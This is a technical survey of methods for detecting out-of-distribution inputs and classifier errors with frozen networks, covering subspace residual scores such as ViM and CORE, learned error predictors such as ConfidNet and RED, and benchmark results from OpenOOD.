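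*Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding* (Sjögren and Trygg, 2021) describes Distance to Modelled Embedding (DIME), which fits a linear subspace to the training features at a layer the user chooses. DIME measures a new input's distance from this subspace and compares it with the distances of held-out in-distribution examples. It needs neither class labels nor a classification layer, so it can also work for networks that predict a number.

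Across image and text tests, DIME's area under the precision-recall curve was on average 0.060 higher than the MSP's and 0.055 higher than that of a Mahalanobis distance without classes. Neither difference was statistically significant. On a network that labels words by part of speech, DIME scored 0.93 at detecting tweets but only 0.59 at detecting strings of random words.

### Virtual-logit Matching

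The residual takes no account of which class an input resembles, and the logits miss what happens in the null space. Virtual-logit Matching (ViM), the main method of Wang and colleagues, combines the two by turning the residual into the logit of an imaginary extra class for OOD inputs:

$$z_0(x) = \alpha\, r(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sum_i \max_k z_k(x_i)}{\sum_i r(x_i)}$$

The sums run over a sample of training images. The constant $\alpha$ makes the new logit as large on average as the largest real logit. Without it, the residual could be too small to affect the softmax or large enough to dominate it. The ViM score is the softmax probability of the extra class:

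$$\mathrm{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha r(x)}}{e^{\alpha r(x)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{\alpha r(x)}$ gives

$$\mathrm{ViM}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(x)}}, \qquad s(x) = \alpha\, r(x) - \log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)}$$

ViM always rises with $s(x)$, so both rank inputs in the same order. The last term is the negative energy $-E(x)$ at temperature 1, which Wang and colleagues call the energy score. ViM therefore ranks inputs by the scaled residual minus this score.

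Suppose an input has logits 8, 2 and 1, and $\alpha$ is 2. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is 8.003.

| Residual | Virtual logit | $s(x)$ | ViM score | MSP |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 6 | −2.003 | 0.12 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 8 | −0.003 | 0.50 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.997 | 0.88 | 0.997 |

The MSP stays the same because the real logits do not change. The ViM score comes from a softmax, but it is not the probability that an input is OOD. The scale $\alpha$ is defined so that a training image with an average residual and an average largest logit gets a virtual logit equal to its largest real one. If the network is confident about such an image, the ViM score is about 0.5, even though the image is ID. Users therefore still have to set the threshold on ID data.

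In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested ViM on the BiT network with ImageNet as the ID data. They used four OOD datasets, including OpenImage-O, a varied set of photographs they had checked by hand. The table shows AUROC.

| OOD data | Energy | Residual | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenImage-O | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.831 | 0.915 |
| Textures | 0.811 | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.989 |
| iNaturalist | 0.845 | 0.768 | 0.857 | 0.893 |
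| ImageNet-O | 0.636 | 0.816 | 0.804 | 0.839 |
| Average | 0.785 | 0.841 | 0.866 | 0.909 |

The Mahalanobis score was the best of the eight baselines on average. ViM outperformed both the residual alone and the energy alone on every dataset, so the two carry partly different information. But the choice of datasets probably helped the scores that use features, because ImageNet-O consists of images selected because they fool detectors, and textures produced by far the largest residuals. On a ViT-B/16, ViM's lead over the Mahalanobis score was negligible, 0.962 against 0.960.

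ViM did less well on an ordinary ResNet-50. In a comparison by Zöngür and colleagues, its FPR95 averaged 62.9% on the four OOD datasets from the neighbor-score tests, worse than energy's 58.4%. ViM was far better than energy on textures, with an FPR95 of 14.9%, but worse on iNaturalist and both scene datasets, including SUN, where its FPR95 was 81.8%.

### CORE

ViM uses only the length of the residual, so it cannot tell whether the residual points in a direction typical of the predicted class. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, measure this direction. They split the feature vector into a part along the weight vector $w_{\hat y}$ of the predicted class $\hat y$ and a part at right angles to it:

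$$h_{\parallel} = \frac{h^{\top}w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_{\hat y}\rVert^2}\,w_{\hat y}, \qquad h_{\perp} = h - h_{\parallel}$$

For each class $c$, they average $h_{\perp}$ over training images and scale the result to unit length, which gives a typical direction $m_c$. A new input's second part should point roughly the same way as that of its predicted class. CORE adds this similarity to the negative energy, after standardizing both on ID data:

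$$\mathrm{CORE}(x) = \mathrm{std}\big(-E(x)\big) + \mathrm{std}\big(\cos(h_{\perp}, m_{\hat y})\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{std}$ means subtracting the ID mean and dividing by the ID standard deviation. A low total marks the input as suspicious.

The residual $h_{\perp}$ can include information the classifier uses, although Yang and colleagues describe it as everything the classifier discards. In the three-feature network, the vector $(3, 1, 9)$ belongs to the first class, so $h_{\perp}$ is $(0, 1, 9)$. The 1 is the logit of the second class, and only $(0, 0, 9)$ lies in the null space. The energy also depends on the second logit, so the two parts of CORE share some information. On ID data, their correlation ranged from 0.06 to 0.49 across five networks.

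The tests covered three convolutional networks and two transformers, with eight OOD datasets for each. The table shows average AUROC. The Mahalanobis column uses features scaled to unit length, and "Direction" is the cosine term of CORE alone.

| Network and training data | Energy | Direction | ViM | Mahalanobis | CORE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.753 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.821 |
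| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.772 | 0.763 | 0.785 | 0.809 | 0.808 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.820 | 0.843 | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.867 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.793 | 0.823 | 0.774 | 0.841 | 0.843 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 0.840 | 0.882 | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.907 |

Among 17 methods, CORE had the highest average over the five networks, 0.849, but it was not the best on every network. ComboOOD, which adds a Mahalanobis distance and a neighbor distance, reached 0.877 and 0.851 on the two CIFAR-100 networks but only 0.712 on the ViT-B/16.

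The typical directions seem to be more informative in transformers. The average cosine was 0.27 higher for ID than for OOD inputs on the ViT-B/16 and 0.33 higher on the Swin-B, but less than 0.09 higher on the convolutional networks.

On ImageNet, the methods' estimates used only about 13 training images per class, which suits CORE because it estimates just one direction per class. When Yang and colleagues repeated the tests with all the training images, CORE still did best of the six methods they compared, but its lead over the Mahalanobis score on the ViT-B/16 was only 0.003.

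### New classes inside the subspace

A residual cannot detect an unfamiliar input whose features lie inside the subspace. Suppose the main directions represent fur, ear shape and muzzle length. A new dog breed may combine them in a way the network has never seen, but any combination of these directions has a residual of zero. A feature vector inside the subspace that is a hundred times longer than normal also has a residual of zero.

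Fine-grained classes are therefore difficult. On the BiT network, the plant images from iNaturalist had the smallest average residual of the four OOD datasets, 4.65 compared with 8.16 for textures. ViM ranked only third among the methods on that dataset.

Shin and Kim (2026) found the same weakness in *Don't Replace, Complement*, which compares 18 detectors on ImageNet using the OpenOOD benchmark. These are some of their AUROC values:

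| Network | OOD data | MSP | ViM | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-B/16 | near | 0.735 | 0.770 | 0.799 |
| ResNet-50 | near | 0.760 | 0.720 | 0.747 |
| Swin-T | near | 0.768 | 0.753 | 0.789 |
| ViT-B/16 | far | 0.860 | 0.929 | 0.933 |
| ResNet-50 | far | 0.852 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Swin-T | far | 0.863 | 0.933 | 0.937 |

ViM was much better than the MSP on far-OOD inputs but worse on near-OOD inputs for two of the three networks. Mahalanobis++ did better than ViM in every row.

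CORE uses the predicted class but can have the same problem. On the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC for CIFAR-10 images was 0.774, below the 0.792 of energy alone. On the near-OOD dataset SSB-Hard, adding the direction also lowered energy's AUROC from 0.703 to 0.676 on the ResNet-50, but raised it from 0.791 to 0.831 on the Swin-B.

Shin and Kim measure distance inside the subspace instead. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates each feature vector with a few directions from a learned list of 6,144. For each class, they take the 16 most active directions and compute the Mahalanobis distance within the space these span. Their score ignores the part of the feature vector outside this space, which a residual would measure. Adding this score to ViM on the ResNet-50 raised the AUROC from 0.720 to 0.774 for near-OOD inputs and from 0.926 to 0.948 for far-OOD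 inputs. The classifier stays frozen, but the user has to train the autoencoder on ID features.

A simpler change is to fit a separate PCA subspace to each class and measure the reconstruction error for the predicted class. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that this improved detection in all 32 comparisons on convolutional networks and in 26 of 32 on fine-tuned vision transformers.

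In the study, the usefulness of residuals also depended on the network. Residual and reconstruction scores were among the best on the fine-tuned transformers, while other scores mostly led on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch. VGG-13's class means lined up much more closely with its classifier weights than the transformers' did, which may explain the difference, but the study shows only a correlation.

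### Choosing the dimension

Every subspace method requires choosing how many directions to keep. Keeping too few leaves ordinary differences between ID images in the residual, while keeping too many means the subspace also includes directions that could have revealed OOD inputs. Sjögren and Trygg tested subspaces that explain between 90% and 100% of the variance in the training features. The best median result came at 99% and the worst at 100%, where almost nothing remains outside the subspace.

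Wang and colleagues instead fix the number of directions at 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and at 512 for the rest. Their results on BiT and ViT-B/16 changed little over a wide range of numbers of directions. They suggest that users who have OOD images could use them to tune the number, but the best setting for detecting images of textures may not suit images of an unfamiliar plant.

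## Second models trained to predict the classifier's errors

Distances and feature residuals follow fixed formulas, so they do not use the classifier's past mistakes. A secondary classifier does. It learns from examples which activations or outputs tend to accompany wrong predictions, and its own confidence becomes the detection score. The logistic regression that weights the layers of the 2018 Mahalanobis detector is a simple case. The usual recipe has four steps:

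1. Run labeled inputs through the frozen network and store its activations or outputs.
2. Give each input a training target. To catch ordinary errors, the target depends on whether the prediction was right. To catch OOD inputs or adversarial examples, it depends on whether the input was normal or abnormal.
3. Train the second model to predict the target from the stored values.
4. Run the second model on each new input and flag the input if the result is on the wrong side of a threshold.

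The methods differ mainly in what the second model is trained to predict. Suppose a network assigns a photograph of a dog probabilities of 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "horse". The prediction is wrong, but the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.6.

### ConfidNet

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, use the probability of the true class as the target, which is 0.3 for the dog. When the prediction is right, this equals the MSP. When it is wrong, it is always lower. With $K$ classes and a true label $y$,

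$$p_y(x) > \tfrac{1}{2} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{correct}, \qquad p_y(x) < \tfrac{1}{K} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{wrong}$$

The classifier's prediction is always correct when the true class has a probability above $1/2$, and always wrong when that probability is below $1/K$. Between these limits, an error can have a higher target than a correct prediction. With three classes, a correct prediction with probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 has a target of 0.4, while an error that gives 0.55 to the wrong class and 0.45 to the true one has a target of 0.45.

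The true label is unknown for a new input, so a second network, ConfidNet, estimates the target from the features. It has five fully connected layers and is trained to minimize the squared difference between its output and the target. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), which extends the method, reports that making the network deeper does not help.

Corbière and colleagues compared the scores on several image classifiers. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), with errors as the positive class.

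| Data and classifier | MSP | Trust Score | ConfidNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 37.7% | 52.2% | 57.4% |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 35.1% | 35.9% | 45.9% |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 48.2% | 43.3% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 45.4% | 38.1% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 72.0% | 66.8% | 73.7% |

ConfidNet did best in every row, but its lead over the MSP was much smaller on the harder datasets. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.921, compared with 0.915 for the MSP.

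The final version of ConfidNet also departs from the frozen setting. After training the second network, Corbière and colleagues copy the classifier's earlier layers and fine-tune the copy to predict confidence. The original classifier's weights and predictions do not change, but the detector no longer uses its features. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning raised the AUPR from 72.7% to 73.7%, which accounts for more than half of the small gain over the MSP.

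### Training on abnormal inputs

ConfidNet's target is undefined for an OOD input, because none of the classifier's classes is correct for it. If the target is instead 1 for correct predictions and 0 for wrong ones, it is always 0 for OOD inputs, since any prediction on them is wrong. Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019) use this target in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* to train Introspection-Net, a three-layer network that takes only the logits as input.

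The second model takes logits as input because the softmax discards their overall level. On an MNIST classifier, the largest logit averaged 16.5 for correctly classified digits and 8.8 for adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The energy score uses the same information, but with a fixed formula instead of a trained model.

Introspection-Net trained on 5,000 normal images and 700 of each abnormal kind. The kinds were ordinary errors, adversarial examples from three attacks, two sorts of random noise and images from two other datasets. Aigrain and Detyniecki made the errors by covering part of each test image with a black square and keeping the images that the classifier then got wrong. These are some of the AUROC values for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10:

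| Abnormal inputs | MSP | Trust Score | Introspection-Net |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Errors on partly covered images | 0.676 | 0.658 | 0.698 |
| Basic iterative attack | 0.144 | 0.561 | 0.979 |
| FGSM | 0.895 | 0.907 | 0.944 |
| DeepFool | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.890 |
| MNIST digits | 0.926 | 0.890 | 0.997 |

The iterative attack made the network more confident than it was on normal images, so the MSP ranked most pairs of normal and attacked images in the wrong order. Introspection-Net learned to recognize the altered logits. But its training data included every kind of abnormal input in the test, while the other two scores used no examples of them. The results therefore show that logits can be used to detect known kinds of abnormal input, but provide little evidence about unknown kinds. Classification errors were the hardest case for Introspection-Net, which detected them only slightly better than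 the MSP did.

A detector built only to find adversarial examples doesn't need to predict whether the classifier is right. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small convolutional network to an intermediate layer of a frozen classifier and trained it to distinguish each training image from an adversarial version of it. On CIFAR-10, the detector's accuracy was above 80%, compared with 50% for guessing, on every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

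The detector worked best when attached to a middle layer for the fast and iterative attacks, but a later layer was better for DeepFool.

A detector trained on one attack could miss another. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a detector trained on FGSM had an accuracy of 89% on new FGSM examples but only 61% on one version of DeepFool. A detector trained on that version of DeepFool had an accuracy of 84% on FGSM. But on CIFAR-10, detectors trained on DeepFool did not transfer well to the other attacks.

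Training a detector can also fail even when the attack is detectable. On the ImageNet subset, a detector trained on one weak iterative attack did no better than guessing, but a detector trained on a stronger version of the attack recognized the weak version with 78% accuracy.

An attacker who also used the detector's gradient reduced the detector's accuracy to near chance on CIFAR-10, while the classifier labeled fewer than 30% of the images correctly. Training the detector against such attacks raised its accuracy above 70%.

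### Adversarial examples as stand-ins for unfamiliar objects

*SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) also trains on clean and adversarial images, but to detect OOD objects with a frozen object detector. For each box the detector predicts, SAFE joins activations from four of the detector's layers into one vector. A small secondary network then learns to distinguish the vectors of objects in clean training images from those of the same objects after an FGSM perturbation. The training data contains no OOD objects.

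The four layers are those where a convolution followed by batch normalization joins a residual connection, which carries activations past some of the layers. Batch normalization rescales activations using averages from the training data, so unfamiliar inputs can produce unusually large values. With PASCAL-VOC as the ID data and OpenImages as the OOD data, SAFE wrongly accepted 20.1% of OOD objects using its four layers, 26.7% using all 60 convolutional layers, and 66.1% using 16 randomly chosen layers that excluded those four.

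The results below are for a detector with a ResNet-50 backbone. BDD100K consists of driving scenes, and the neighbor score is the distance to the 100th-nearest training example.

| ID data | OOD data | Neighbor FPR95 | SAFE FPR95 | Neighbor AUROC | SAFE AUROC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PASCAL-VOC | OpenImages | 55.7% | 20.1% | 0.851 | 0.923 |
| PASCAL-VOC | MS-COCO | 54.5% | 47.4% | 0.861 | 0.803 |
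| BDD100K | OpenImages | 44.5% | 16.0% | 0.884 | 0.946 |
| BDD100K | MS-COCO | 47.3% | 32.6% | 0.875 | 0.890 |

SAFE accepted fewer OOD objects in all four tests, but its AUROC on PASCAL-VOC against MS-COCO was lower than the neighbor score's and even the MSP's (0.835). How well adversarial changes substitute for unfamiliar objects therefore depends on the objects. The changes must also be large enough for the secondary network to learn to recognize them, but small enough to preserve the image content. Wilson and colleagues used a size of 8 for the ResNet-50 and 1 for their other backbone.

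### RED and the prediction residual

ConfidNet and Introspection-Net build a new confidence score from scratch. RED keeps the MSP and learns to correct it. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, start from the same target as Introspection-Net, $c_i = 1$ for a correct prediction and $c_i = 0$ for a wrong one. They then subtract the classifier's confidence:

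$$r_i = c_i - \mathrm{MSP}(x_i)$$

This is the prediction residual. For the dog it is $0 - 0.6 = -0.6$. A correct prediction with an MSP of 0.8 has a residual of $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. Residuals are negative for errors and zero or positive for correct predictions, and the most confident errors have the most negative residuals.

RED predicts the residual with a Gaussian process, a regression model in which similar examples have similar values. A function called a kernel defines the similarity. RED adds two kernels, one for the inputs and one for the softmax outputs:

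$$k(x_i, x_j) = k_{\mathrm{in}}(x_i, x_j) + k_{\mathrm{out}}\big(p(x_i), p(x_j)\big)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the full list of class probabilities. Both kernels have the form

$$s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

which equals $s^2$ for identical vectors and falls toward zero as they move apart. The length $\ell$ controls how fast it falls, and RED fits a separate length for each feature. It chooses these lengths, the two values of $s^2$ and a noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ to make the observed residuals as probable as possible.

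Put the similarities between all pairs of training examples in a matrix $K$, their residuals in a vector $r$, and the similarities between a new input and the training examples in a vector $k_*$. The Gaussian process then gives an expected residual and a variance:

$$\bar r(x) = k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}r$$

$$v(x) = k(x,x) - k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}k_*$$

The detection score for errors is $\mathrm{MSP}(x) + \bar r(x)$, and low values suggest an error. The variance $v(x)$ is a separate score for unfamiliar inputs. Once the kernels are fitted, the variance formula does not use the residuals, so $v(x)$ depends only on how similar the new input is to the training examples. Computing the exact inverse would be slow for large datasets, so RED uses an approximation that summarizes the data with 50 points.

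Suppose there are only two training examples. One is an error with an MSP of 0.9, so its residual is −0.9. The other is a correct prediction with an MSP of 0.8, so its residual is 0.2. Their features and outputs differ so much that their similarity is practically zero. Each kernel has $s^2 = 0.05$, and the noise variance is 0.01. The matrix $K + \sigma_n^2 I$ then has 0.11 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

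Now take four new inputs, all with an MSP of 0.75.

| New input | Similarity to the error | Similarity to the correct example | Expected residual | Corrected score | Variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Resembles the error | 0.08 | 0 | −0.65 | 0.10 | 0.042 |
| Resembles the correct example | 0 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.042 |
| Resembles neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.100 |
| Resembles the error in its outputs only | 0.04 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.42 | 0.085 |

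In the first row, the expected residual is $0.08 \times (-0.9)/0.11 = -0.65$, which lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.10. The variance is $0.10 - 0.08^2/0.11 = 0.042$. In the third row, there is nothing to learn from, so the score stays at the MSP and the variance is at its maximum.

Qiu and Miikkulainen argue that RED makes almost no correction far from the training data. This is true in the third row but not in the fourth, where the features are unfamiliar but the probabilities are familiar, so the output kernel still changes the score a good deal. Many OOD inputs probably belong in the fourth row, since a network can assign an unfamiliar photograph the same probabilities as an ordinary one. The high variance would still be a warning sign for these inputs.

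### RED on 125 small datasets

The main comparison used 125 datasets from the UCI repository, a collection of mostly small tables of measurements. The base classifier was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Qiu and Miikkulainen ranked eight methods on each dataset by average precision for errors, with 1 as the best rank. Entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. The last three columns give the number of datasets on which RED was significantly better, not significantly different, or significantly worse.

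| Method | Mean rank | RED better | No difference | RED worse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RED | 1.39 | – | – | – |
| MSP | 2.93 | 87 | 35 | 0 |
| Entropy | 3.47 | 74 | 47 | 1 |
| Trust Score | 3.92 | 53 | 44 | 16 |
| Introspection-Net | 5.34 | 93 | 29 | 0 |
| ConfidNet | 6.13 | 100 | 22 | 0 |
| Bayesian linear model on logits | 6.19 | 92 | 17 | 0 |
| Gaussian process on inputs alone | 6.59 | 98 | 23 | 1 |

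The counts add up to fewer than 125 because some methods could not run on every dataset and a few classifiers made no errors to detect.

The model in the last row, which ranked last, also uses a Gaussian process but predicts correctness directly from the inputs. RED's advantage therefore seems to come at least as much from starting with the MSP and using the softmax outputs as from the Gaussian process. Learning a confidence score from scratch worked poorly on these datasets, where the other learned scores all ranked below the MSP.

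The experiment favored RED. RED's kernel settings are sensitive to their starting values, so Qiu and Miikkulainen tried 20 random starts in each run and reported the average of the three that scored best on the metric being measured. They say that training-set statistics can identify good starts, but they did not use those statistics for the reported results. The MSP has no settings to choose, and they describe no such selection for ConfidNet or Introspection-Net. Selecting RED's best starts therefore weakens the finding that RED was never significantly worse than the MSP.

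The comparison also put ConfidNet at a disadvantage. ConfidNet relies on reusing what the classifier has learned, but it received the raw measurements instead of the classifier's features.

On image classifiers, all the learned methods read the logits, and the differences were smaller. The table shows average precision for errors.

| Network and data | MSP | Entropy | Trust Score | Introspection-Net | ConfidNet | RED |
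|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 47.1% | 47.9% | 48.8% | 42.1% | 45.8% | 49.9% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 48.1% | 51.2% | 40.5% | 48.3% | 52.5% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 71.8% | 73.0% | 72.6% | 69.7% | 72.1% | 73.4% |

RED again performed best, but on CIFAR-100 it beat entropy, which needs no training, by less than half a percentage point. ConfidNet did worse than the MSP on both CIFAR-10 networks, whereas Corbière and colleagues had found that it outperformed the MSP when it used the features.

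### RED's variance on abnormal inputs

Qiu and Miikkulainen also tested whether the variance could detect OOD and adversarial inputs without training RED on either. It was significantly better than the MSP on 101 of the 125 datasets for OOD inputs and on 122 for adversarial inputs.

Both kinds of abnormal input were artificial. Each feature of the OOD inputs was drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance as the real feature. Real measurements, such as height and weight, are often correlated. Real inputs from an unfamiliar source could therefore look much more like the training data than these random inputs did.

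Qiu and Miikkulainen built the adversarial test without running an attack. They copied the features of correctly classified training examples and replaced the classifier's output with a probability of 1 for a wrong class. Every such case therefore had an MSP of 1, the highest possible value, so MSP could not flag these cases as errors. The test shows that RED can detect a mismatch between features and outputs, but not how it responds to a real adversarial example, where the attack changes the input and usually the network's internal activations too.

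The gain was smaller on real images. For the VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as OOD inputs, average precision was 86.3% for the variance and 83.0% for the MSP. The test set contained equal numbers of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, so guessing would give about 50%. RED's input kernel compared logits instead of images in this test, so a change in features that left the logits the same could not affect the variance.

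### Too few errors to learn from

An accurate classifier gives the second model few errors to learn from. RED cannot learn to correct errors if the classifier is right on all its training and validation data. Training the second model on held-out data makes the examples more realistic but can leave even fewer errors. When Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on a held-out 10% of MNIST, its AUPR for the simplest network fell from 57.3% to 33.4%, below the MSP's 37.7%.

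On CIFAR-100, training the second model on held-out data barely changed the AUPR, which was 73.9% instead of 73.7%. The classifier was 95.6% accurate on its training images and 66.0% on held-out ones. A held-out set of 5,000 images would therefore contain about 1,700 errors, nearly as many as the roughly 2,000 among the 45,000 training images.

High-confidence errors are rarer still. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested frozen convolutional networks and found only about 15 errors among 600 predictions with an MSP of at least 0.9. A second model is most useful for finding these errors, because the MSP misses them.

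Having few errors to train on is a bigger problem if the second model must also classify them by type. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) trained a probe on a robot model's internal activations. In one dataset, the smallest failure classes had only 6 to 16 examples each, even after merging, too few to measure accuracy for each class.

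The choice of target and training method can help. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *TCPα*, trained a ConfidNet-style model on a frozen classifier that assigns recordings of Indian classical music to 12 ragas, or melodic frameworks. The classifier made about one error for every eight correct predictions. Their target is 1 for correct predictions, and for errors it is

$$\frac{p_y}{p_{\hat y} + p_y + \alpha}$$

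where $p_{\hat y}$ is the probability of the predicted class. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the dog's target is $0.3/(0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.3$. Errors always have targets below $1/(2 + 2\alpha)$, so they never overlap with correct predictions. They also made sure that each training batch of 64 examples contained 20 errors, and gave more weight to classes with few errors.

| Score | AUPR for errors | AUROC |
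|---|---:|---:|
| MSP | 50.6% | 0.836 |
| Energy | 56.9% | 0.863 |
| True-class probability, ordinary training | 25.4% | 0.851 |
| True-class probability, balanced training | 83.1% | 0.974 |
| New target, ordinary training | 74.3% | 0.913 |
| New target, balanced training | 96.0% | 0.995 |

With ConfidNet's target, balanced training turned a score worse than the MSP on AUPR into a much better one. Separating the targets cannot fully explain the new target's success, because labels of 1 and 0 separate them even more clearly, yet a model trained on those labels had an AUROC of only 0.768. Singh and colleagues think the model learns more from the graded values. They chose the batch mix and $\alpha$ on the same music dataset, so the near-perfect result may be optimistic. With the same settings, the method also raised AUROC from 0.771 to 0.958 on a separate task, detecting vocal ornaments.

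A second model can also be trained on a task whose labels can be generated automatically in any number. In *Trust, but Verify*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2023) rotate images by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train a single layer on the frozen features to recognize the rotation. When this layer has low confidence that an unrotated test image is upright, the classifier is more likely to be wrong about that image. They add the layer's confidence to an existing score such as the MSP, and need examples of the classifier's errors only to choose the weight of that confidence in the sum.

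### What extra information helps

A second model can improve on the MSP only if its inputs contain information that the MSP does not. *ShiftGuard* (2026) combined confidence and entropy with the distance to the center of the predicted class, for a classifier of animals and vehicles. Errors were farther from the center on average (0.714) than correct predictions (0.558), but adding the distance made error detection worse. The 1,000 images used to fit the second model included only 76 errors.

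In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) find that distances measuring class separation mostly repeat information in the MSP, so combining the two adds little. The part of the features outside the main subspace does add information. Their detector measures neighbor distances within this part and combines them with the MSP. It needs no second network but uses validation data to choose one weight. Adding these distances improves detection most where the MSP is weak.

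For models that match images with text, an error predictor may need the class names as well as the image. CLIP turns images and phrases into vectors in a shared space and labels an image with the class name whose vector is closest. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network on frozen CLIP vectors to predict whether the label was wrong. On ImageNet, the second network's AUROC was 0.787 with only the image vector as input, below the 0.808 of CLIP's own softmax confidence. Adding the vector of the predicted class name raised the second network's AUROC to 0.888. The full method, which also uses a mixture of all the class-name vectors weighted by their relevance to the image, reached 0.895.

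In these tests, predicting whether CLIP was right or wrong worked better than predicting the size of its loss. On ImageNet, before any weighting of errors, the AUROC was 0.886 for the first and 0.848 for the second. On ragas, by contrast, graded targets did better. One possible reason is that errors were more common in the CLIP tests, where CLIP was right on only 62.7% of images on average across the 13 datasets.

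### New data and confident mistakes

A second network can be confidently wrong in the same way as the first. Qiu and Miikkulainen point out that ConfidNet and Introspection-Net return a score with no measure of its uncertainty. The scaling argument for ReLU networks also applies to such models. If the output is a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, moving the features far enough in one direction will usually push the score close to 0 or 1, but the score may not mark the input as suspicious. A Gaussian process with RED's kernels avoids this problem because its expected residual returns to zero and its variance rises when both features and outputs are far from the training data.

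Error predictors can also perform poorly after less extreme changes in the data. When Singh and colleagues applied their trained model to a different collection of raga recordings, its AUROC was 0.626, compared with 0.806 for the MSP. Fine-tuning the model on labels for 5% of the new training data raised its AUROC to 0.982, with the raga classifier still frozen.

ViLU lost most of its advantage in a similar test. When Lafon and colleagues trained it separately for each of 13 datasets, its average FPR95 for errors was 40.7 percentage points lower than for CLIP's softmax confidence. When they trained it once on a large collection of captioned images and applied it to 12 datasets, the average was 68.6%, compared with 70.5% for the softmax confidence. A version given only image vectors did much worse, at 89.1%.

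Updating the network that the second model reads can also invalidate the second model's threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examined probes, which are small models that read a larger model's activations to flag unwanted inputs. With the old threshold, the false-positive rate at least doubled after an update in eight of nine tests with linear probes and in seven of nine with small neural networks. Updates affected the ranking of inputs much less. Resetting the threshold brought the rate back to between half and twice its target in all nine tests for both kinds of probe.

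## Performance on unattacked data

Adding a post-hoc score leaves classification accuracy unchanged. OpenOOD v1.5 (Zhang et al.) reports 76.18% accuracy for an ImageNet ResNet-50 with every post-hoc score. Methods that retrain the network can change accuracy. For example, MOS, which trains a two-level classifier, had an accuracy of 72.81%.

Accuracy changes if the system refuses to answer flagged inputs. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 in-distribution images and gets 760 right. A detector flags 50 of them, 35 errors and 15 correct predictions. The system now answers 950 images and gets 745 right. Its accuracy rises from 76.0% to 78.4%, but it gives 15 fewer correct answers. A useful evaluation therefore also reports how many correctly classified in-distribution inputs the detector flags and how many out-of-distribution or misclassified inputs it catches.

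### OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues compared the test settings of more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. Some papers also tuned their detectors on the OOD test images. The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, published in 2024, standardizes the datasets, networks and tuning procedure. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it averages results over three separately trained ResNet-18 networks and tunes each score on 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that do not appear in the test. It leaves out resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet because artifacts in those images make them easy to detect.

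For ImageNet, the near-OOD group consists of NINCO and SSB-Hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K. The far-OOD group consists of iNaturalist plants, Textures and OpenImage-O. The table shows AUROC for at least one score from each available family.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
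| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.798 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.802 | 0.829 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
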